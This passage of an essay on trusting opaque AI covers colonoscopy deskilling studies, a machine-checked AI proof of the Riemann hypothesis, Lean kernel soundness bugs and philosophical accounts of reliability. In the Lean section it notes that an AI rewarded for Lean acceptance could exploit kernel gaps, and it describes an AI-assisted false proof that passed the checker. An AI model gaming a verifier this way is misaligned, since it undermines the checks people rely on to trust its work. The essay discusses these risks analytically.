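| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Their detection rate stayed somewhat higher afterwards, but mostly because the doctors with the lowest rates performed few of the later examinations. The difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69.

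The studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. Their study had no control group, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss.

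### Practising with a system or relying on it

Go players improved while the Polish doctors may have got worse. Neither group could follow how its systems worked, so opacity can't explain the difference. The way they used the systems is a more likely explanation. Professional Go players choose their own moves in serious games and compare them with a program's afterwards. The four grandmasters likewise committed to an answer before they saw AlphaZero's. In the apartment experiments, too, people corrected a model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimates first.

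A polyp detector marks the screen while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor can search less. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had this help. Doctors also get little feedback when they work without the detector, because they may never find out that they missed a polyp, whereas a Go player soon sees the effect of a bad move.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Go and colonoscopy differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it. Help during the task can also teach some people. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later had better quality measures when they worked independently. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting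 benefit for beginners. A direct test could compare doctors who mark polyps in recorded examinations before seeing the AI's marks with doctors who see the marks from the start.

Losing some unaided skill matters more because AI isn't always available and sometimes misses things. A polyp that the system fails to mark will go unnoticed unless the doctor is still looking for polyps.

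## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine before anyone understood it

A polyp detector marks a spot on the screen but gives the doctor no evidence that the mark is right. In mathematics, an AI system can supply a proof along with its answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, and Alpöge could not yet explain all of it. Other mathematicians certified it as correct the next day.

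The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. It implies that the count of primes up to any number stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. If the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. As *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains, the function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2. An online database lists more than 103 billion of them, and every one does. But no list, however long, could rule out an exception further on, so testing examples could never settle the question.

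Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). In a four-page note accompanying the code, Alpöge described choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, Alpöge admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that the note's summary of them "might make zero sense".

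### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, which are written so strictly that a small program can check every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes Lean's two layers. A large outer layer translates what people or AI systems write, including their shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small core, called the kernel, checks the result one step at a time.

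In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose a file contains a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and another that 12 is divisible by 4. Applying the first to the second gives a proof that 12 is even. To check this step, the kernel only has to compare what the first proof needs with what the second supplies. If the second had been a proof that 10 is divisible by 5, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof contains an enormous number of such steps, none of which requires judgement.

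Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, with no information about who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. The computation Claude used to produce the proof stayed as opaque as any other language model's.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) argues that a machine-checked proof is enough for mathematical knowledge, even if nobody understands the proof yet. It starts from the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved the theorem with a program that worked through 1,834 cases for more than a month. Nobody could check all the cases by hand, but the programmers knew what the program was doing at every point.

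By contrast, a neural network that labelled all 1,834 cases "colourable" would give people only the evidence of its track record, even if it had been right on every earlier case. But if an opaque system writes out a full proof, people can run it through a checker whose every step they understand. Their belief then rests on the checker, so they don't need to understand the system or the proof.

### Proving the wrong statement

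Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London warned in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) against trusting AI-written Lean code too quickly. His four tests check that the code states the right theorem, compiles, proves exactly that statement, and does not exploit a fault in Lean.

Buzzard illustrated the danger of a wrong statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A plausible attempt to write this in Lean reads, in ordinary notation:

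for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

This error would have been discovered as soon as someone tried to prove the statement and failed. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would satisfy the condition. The statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

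An expert can spot such errors in a line or two of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needed more than 10,000 lines on top of the standard library. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

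Formal code can also prove a true result that is weaker than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to think the papers would fail the tests. But a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have believed that a computer had checked its main result.

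The Riemann proof had an advantage because its final theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this formal statement the year before. Experts had therefore written and vetted the statement before the proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to the proof.

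### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

Compiling 17 million lines is itself difficult. Mathlib, which has more than 700 contributors, has only about 2.5 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

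*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and got the same exported proof. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), the archive held 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader. One of the builds ran in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, because AI-written code might do harm when it runs.

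A library that large could also contain its own altered version of the hypothesis under the official name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. They then used two independent tools to compare that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proved, and both comparisons showed that the two were identical.

Volunteers also checked the proof's assumptions. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave a step unproved. Maier reports that a text search found no uses of it, and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

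### Could Lean itself be wrong?

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI help, and it passed Lean's kernel.

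de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. In certain complicated definitions, part of the input dropped out before the kernel had checked it. An author could hide an invalid expression there and obtain a proof of "False", from which any statement at all follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

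A second checker, nanoda, had also passed the false proof. It did not have the kernel bug, but an older version had a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. The comparison tool would not have helped either, because according to release notes from Lean (2026), someone could exploit the kernel bug even if their work had to pass the tool.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who has long worked on the rival system Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he compares relying on one to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken as well. But nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected Kumar's proof. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date.

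A proof's origin makes no difference to the kernel's rules, but this episode shows that it should affect how hard people test the kernel. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on an obscure gap in how the kernel handles definitions, but an AI system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output could find such a gap and use it, because acceptance is only a proxy for truth, though an unusually good one. In the following weeks, developers used AI to attack the kernel and found and fixed three more such faults, according to the September release notes from Lean (2026).

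They also built new checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent if standard set theory is. The proof rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the checker itself, but not mistakes in the software that compiles and runs it. The developers therefore translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to make a second checker, con-ron. It is very unlikely that faults in both languages' tools would let the same false proof through.

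Claude wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, so one Claude-written program helped to certify another. This circularity would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker, but nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's official kernel also accepted the Riemann proof, and Claude wrote none of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that AI models are statistical, while a proof checker is an old-fashioned program that applies fixed rules literally.

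Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks at MIT, told *Scientific American* that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Referees could not be nearly as sure of an earlier long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took until 2014 and about 20 person-years.

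On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician made public a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a 940-page manuscript that, by Masullo's own account, is far from ready. The machine-checked proof was certified in a day, although nobody could read its 17 million lines, while mathematicians are still working through the manuscript Masullo wrote for people to read.

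### What mathematicians can explain so far

Alpöge's note did give some of the ideas. The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. So if someone can build such a polynomial with a root repeated ten times at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions.

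The method doesn't transfer easily to whole numbers, because mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and a whole number has no derivative in the usual sense. Alpöge started from a simpler setting, with new ideas from Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. To apply the same techniques to the full problem, he and Claude tried a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each lift stood in for one repetition. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have length √X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. In an extract that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says this suggestion, one of many surprising ones from Claude, would be enough to astonish other mathematicians.

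Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 must be 0. The proof uses a much more elaborate conflict of this kind to get bounds related to the exponent 1/2.

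Rubinstein wrote the guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and its 22 November version runs to 265 pages. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that a central part of the guide's argument still depends on the code, because Rubinstein had not yet worked it out fully in words.

The code has become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new versions of the proof. Techno-Science (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is written to be readable, while the other is as compact as possible, at about 76,000. Both prove the same results as the original. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day.

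The compact version is more than 200 times shorter than the original, yet nobody needed to understand the whole proof to produce it. Whenever Claude removed something, Lean could confirm that the rest still proved the theorem. People shortening a proof on paper have no such check, and usually have to understand the proof first. In October, for example, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later condensed the argument to half a page.

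Much of the original length was probably unnecessary, since Alpöge wrote on X that the code "is full of garbage". The November note put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure, some of them into December, although Alpöge admitted on 23 November that it was a joke and apologised. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Anyone could test the Lean code, but Alpöge had kept the written draft private, so readers had only his word for its length.

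Root.cz describes two translations of the code into ordinary mathematical language, a 1,687-page version from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and a 1,155-page version by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the writing in both, and no person has independently reviewed either in full. Lean checked the original proof, but no kernel can check an English translation, which may misdescribe a correct proof just as Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of a correct sum.

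The shortest account so far is *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page paper that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote with help from ChatGPT and published on 2 December. In MeteoWeb's explanation of the main result, Holtz takes a particular weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The sample at j⁴ gets the weight 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power. If the average of these samples stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because any zero off the line would make the sum swing high enough to exceed the limit.

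Mathematicians can follow this part with tools they had before November. But Holtz does not prove the hardest part of the argument, that the average stays below the limit. The paper relies on the full Lean proof for that.

### What people want from a proof

Many mathematicians were unhappy with how the result arrived. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which this proof "doesn't answer". Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so confirming it was only a small part of what mathematicians had hoped for.

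Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which Terence Tao said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. After the announcement, Tao acknowledged the progress but said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". He compared the approach to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. That was an early judgement, and the links Rubinstein describes between primes and elliptic curves may turn out to be the sort of connection Tao had in mind.

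Part of what is lost is knowledge that never appears in a proof, such as which steps matter and which are routine. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra". Alpöge has some of it for the parts he steered, but there may be no one to ask about much of the rest.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should count something as a proof only if people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. A traditional proof lets readers see for themselves, at least in principle, why a theorem is true. The Lean code doesn't let them do this, so they have to trust the checkers.

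If the Lean code is not a proof, as they propose, then people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true although nobody has proved it. In an earlier paper, Duede and Davey accept that people can gain mathematical knowledge from a proof no human can read. The two positions are compatible, but together they imply that people can know a mathematical result that nobody has proved, which most mathematicians would find stranger than the idea that some proofs are unreadable. It seems simpler to call the code a proof and say that it lacks something mathematicians usually get from one.

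Even a short proof can be checked without being understood. Earlier in 2026, AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial equations. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that a brief calculation verifies it. But Tao observed that a typical example of that kind would have to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 adjustable numbers, so the counterexample looked like a massive coincidence and was very unlikely to have come from blind search.

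Tao responded with what he calls a digestion, rebuilding the example by multiplying simple polynomials. This removed most of the apparent coincidences, though one still lacked a satisfactory geometric explanation. People could easily check every step of the result from the start, but they still did not know where it came from. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, says every AI-generated proof starts out as an "unsolved exposition problem".

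Other mathematicians put certainty first. Hales, who spent more than a decade on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics above all for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Certainty is immediately useful here. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or one of its generalisations, and many no longer need to. Within days, *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cited Alpöge's Lean theorems.

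The proof covers only the zeta function and a family of closely related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, so theorems that assume broader versions of the hypothesis are still conditional. On 29 November, Axiom announced an extension to further functions. Its code compiles, but it takes three results from the literature as axioms. Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems, which Lean can't do.

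Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wants understanding as much as Conrad does but defends the release of the proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, on the blog Persiflage (2026), he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argues that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He describes Alpöge as having found a book that contains a proof, and says "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read it.

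This seems the better view of the release, because withholding the code would not have helped anyone understand the proof sooner. Within two weeks, other people had shortened it, outlined its argument and isolated a part they could explain in six pages. Conrad's objection is stronger as a criticism of how mathematicians reward results. If the credit goes to whoever first writes a proof that Lean accepts, few people may want to spend years explaining it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

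### Why few other fields have such a checker

People checked the conclusion about the Riemann hypothesis long before they could learn much from it, whereas the black box critique usually predicts trouble with both checking and learning. The checking worked because mathematicians had agreed in advance on an exact statement, a short list of axioms and a complete set of rules for deriving the statement from the axioms, and because the file contained everything needed to judge the proof.

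Medicine has no comparable check. Someone could write "this patient will survive pneumonia at home" in a formal language, but no axioms would settle it, because the answer depends on the patient's lungs, the available care and facts that nobody recorded. A checker could confirm that a diagnosis follows from certain premises, but a doctor would still have to find out whether those premises are true. Infobae quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in response to the proof that progress in areas with automatic evaluation does not carry over to tasks that require experiments in the real world.

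Software comes closest to mathematics, because a program's behaviour follows from its code. Lean began as a tool for verifying software, and con-leche shows that people can prove useful facts about a working program. But someone has to write down what the program should do, and that specification can be wrong in the same way as the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the health programme's developers had formally verified that their algorithm ranked patients by expected cost, sicker patients would still have missed out.

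## Whether relying on an opaque system can be justified

A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis has nothing like Lean's kernel to check it. The doctor can't follow the computation and often has to act before anyone can test the result. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in this position can be justified in believing the system's output.

### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that such a belief can be justified. They were writing about computer simulations, but other philosophers have since applied their view, computational reliabilism, to AI. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman:

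1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true beliefs most of the time.
2. Some computer systems are reliable even though nobody can follow their workings.
3. Beliefs that come from those systems are therefore justified.

Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck. If a reliable machine makes one good cup, the next is likely to be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

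In Goldman's theory, the process has to be reliable, but nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek also ask for evidence of this, because scientists have to defend their methods. They list four kinds. Researchers can check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can compare different models of the same thing, such as a simulation of an epidemic that represents individual people and another that represents populations linked by travel. They can look at a method's past successes and failures. Finally, they can ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak evidence on its own.

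Each kind of evidence must also be reliable. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation starts by placing two groups of people at random on a grid. If the random number generator is faulty, the results may be wrong even if the rest of the program is carefully written. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. For a medical network, it usually ends with something like a biopsy, which doesn't depend on the network.

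*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends the same view for algorithms in general and argues that transparency can mislead. In one of its cases, an algorithm labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals. The paper argues that transparency would justify believing the labels, while evidence about reliability would show that nobody should. The pneumonia project partly supports this, since its logistic regression model was readable and still learned that asthma lowers risk. But few people who want readable models think readability alone makes a model right.

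### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

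Some ethicists conclude that if careful testing can justify using a drug whose workings nobody understands, it can also justify using an opaque AI system. They add that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it may lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes them as calling this preference a "lethal prejudice".

The comparison with drugs depends on how well people test the AI system. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas many studies of medical AI only measure accuracy on stored images, often from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A system tested only in this way is more like a drug that has worked in the laboratory but hasn't yet been tested on patients.

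*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer readable systems, which is a reason to build them even if they are less accurate. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 80 of every 100 patients correctly, a black box diagnoses 92 and a readable model 89. If half of doctors follow the black box and the rest ignore it, they will get about 86 right. If nine in ten follow the readable model, they will get about 88 right. This is a good practical argument, but it would no longer hold if doctors became comfortable with black boxes.

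### Reliable at what, and for whom?

A claim that a system is reliable should specify what it reliably predicts. The health programme's algorithm reliably predicted spending but not need. The pneumonia network could reliably predict which patients would die under existing care, but not which would die if treated at home.

Even a slightly different question can change how reliable a system is. Suppose a face recognition system searches 10,001 people for one suspect and classifies 99% of people correctly. It will flag about 100 innocent people and probably the suspect. A police officer who believes that a flagged person is the suspect will therefore be right only about 1% of the time. Durán and Formanek could reply that believing every flag is an unreliable process, because it usually leads to a false belief. That reply works, but it requires someone to measure reliability separately for each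 way people use the system.

A system's accuracy on past cases may also not carry over to new ones. Suppose a network is right for 95% of typical patients and 60% of unusual ones. The same network will be 91.5% accurate in a hospital where one patient in ten is unusual, but 77.5% accurate in one where half are.

Someone may also create a case that ordinary tests don't include. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a small printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When they placed it in a scene, classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. A good record on normal photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

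*Stop comparing spells*, a paper on medical statistics, argues that people could have predicted failures outside the training setting if they had been able to read the reasoning built into the methods. Its examples include the health programme and the X-ray networks that recognised hospitals. The argument partly holds for the X-ray networks, but the health programme's fault was in its target, which people could understand without reading the model.

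The paper's example from heart medicine shows that people don't necessarily check simple methods either. Doctors use QTc, a heartbeat interval adjusted for heart rate, to judge the risk of dangerous rhythms. There are several short formulas for the adjustment, and the choice affects which patients appear to be at risk. Yet doctors routinely accept the number without knowing which formula produced it.

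### Being right by luck

Someone who glances at a stopped clock at exactly the right moment will form a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that they know it. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system is in a similar position. In their main example, an AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Their argument is roughly as follows:

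1. People don't know something if they are right only by luck.
2. AI systems can malfunction, and a doctor can't check whether an opaque system's output is correct.
3. When the stakes are high, a doctor who believes the output is therefore right only by luck, even with evidence that the system is reliable.
4. So the doctor doesn't know that the prediction is true.

They support this with a version of what philosophers call a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. They assess this from the doctor's perspective. If the system had malfunctioned, the doctor would have seen a similar number and believed it.

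Suppose the system malfunctions one day in 50. It is right 50% of the time on those days and 95% of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, so the doctor has good evidence for trusting it. But on days when it malfunctions, the doctor can't tell that half its predictions are wrong.

This argument may rule out too much. A doctor can't check most blood test results either, and laboratory machines also malfunction, yet we usually say that a doctor knows a patient's blood sugar from the laboratory report. One difference is that laboratory staff regularly run samples with known values through their machines, so a fault is unlikely to last. If these checks are why the doctor knows, a hospital could check an AI system similarly, by regularly comparing its outputs with confirmed diagnoses. This would be slow for cancer recurrence, which may take years to appear.

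Doctors also often have to act without knowledge. If a treatment is worthwhile whenever the risk of recurrence is above 20%, a doctor with good evidence that the risk is about 40% can be justified in recommending it without knowing whether the cancer will return. The luck objection is therefore stronger against a doctor's claim to know than against the decision to use the system.

### AlphaFold's untested predictions

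AlphaFold has a stronger record than most medical AI. It predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, which is slow and expensive to measure. By 2020, the main public database held about 170,000 structures, most of them measured by experiment. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million, so biologists will never test most of them.

The evidence comes partly from a competition that biologists hold every two years, in which entrants predict protein structures before the measurements are public. AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 did far better in 2020. The competition is a much better test than comparing predictions with published structures that may have been in the training data. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that AlphaFold 2's record justifies believing that its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation.

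AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely that part of the prediction would match a measured structure. Biologists can test the scores on known proteins by checking whether high-scoring parts match better than low-scoring ones. This partly answers the luck objection, because users can tell from a low score that a part may be wrong. But the same network produces the scores, so it could give a high score to a wrong prediction for a protein unlike those in the tests.

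*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that AlphaFold forces people to give up one of three plausible claims:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that science already knows.
- Scientific knowledge can't depend on something that no human can access.

No person knows a general principle that explains how proteins fold, so AlphaFold's predictions don't follow from one that anyone could state. The paper argues that science can still know such a principle, even if it is hidden in AlphaFold's network. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know things that no individual scientist knows.

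The paper defends the second claim by comparing AlphaFold with a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, knowing how often AlphaFold is right wouldn't be enough to know that a particular structure is right.

But the odds are the same for every lottery ticket, including the winner, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein. In this respect it is more like a thermometer, which can give someone knowledge of the temperature even if they know nothing about how it works. One possible reply is that scientists know the theory behind thermometers. Even so, it seems easier to give up the second claim than to accept that science knows a principle of protein folding that no scientist has been able to state.

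### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

How much justification a prediction needs depends on what people do with it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they show that it is right. In Duede's view, opacity is a serious problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, but it need not matter when the output only suggests where to look.

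Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and a number called its signature, which they calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed. They then measured how much each geometric property affected the network's error and found that three mattered most. Those three led the mathematicians to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and to conjecture how it was related to the signature.

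A conjecture suggested by a neural network still needs an ordinary mathematical proof, and neither the network's accuracy nor its workings can form part of one. If an opaque system produces a formal proof, mathematicians can justify relying on it by verifying it with a transparent proof checker.

Duede classifies protein folding as a case where scientists treat the network's outputs as findings. But scientists can also use a predicted structure as a starting point for ideas they then test. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes drug researchers who use AlphaFold's structures to generate possible molecules, then test the chosen ones in the laboratory. If a structure is wrong, a molecule based on it will probably fail the test. A biologist who publishes a predicted structure as a fact about the protein has no such test.

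Even in discovery, people check only what the system suggests. If a network ranks a useless molecule highly, the laboratory will find out, but nobody may ever test a useful one ranked near the bottom. Researchers can estimate how often the network misses useful molecules by testing a random sample of the rejected ones.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Being justified in believing a prediction is different from understanding why it is right. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to this understanding is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what the model does to what happens in the world.

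In Schelling's segregation model, each person on a grid moves if fewer than 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group. Repeating this rule produces segregated neighbourhoods, even though everyone would accept being in the minority. Anyone can follow the model with coins on a chessboard, but it shows only how segregation *could* arise. To explain segregation in an actual city, researchers needed evidence that people there moved because too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group, and they did not have any until years later.

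Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Another predicts future illnesses from medical records. It has trouble with some kinds of diabetes, probably because it partly relies on which tests doctors order. Its patterns are useful mainly as hypotheses for further research.
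- The last guesses people's sexual orientation from dating website photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it scored an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such photographs, which tell us nothing about hormones.

Since opacity is the same in all three cases, Sullivan concludes that it can't explain why they provide different amounts of understanding. This is convincing for those cases, but opacity can make link uncertainty harder to reduce. Doctors have excellent evidence that pneumonia changes how lungs look in an X-ray, but the networks that Zech and colleagues studied relied partly on which hospital took the image. Evidence about lungs couldn't show what a particular network was using, so researchers had to find that out separately.

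How much a system's opacity matters also depends on what we mean by understanding. A doctor may understand that a mole is suspicious because of its appearance without knowing which features led a neural network to flag it. If the network relies on a visual sign of cancer that is new to medicine, nobody can explain that sign until someone identifies it.

### Who answers for the result?

The arguments so far concern one person and one system, but scientists usually depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Koskinen argues that this dependence requires trust, which differs from reliance. People rely on a rope, and may be disappointed if it breaks, but only someone who can be held responsible can betray their trust. Koskinen's argument runs as follows:

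1. Scientists may depend on work they can't check only if they can trust someone who understands it and takes responsibility for it.
2. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results.
3. The system can't take responsibility itself.
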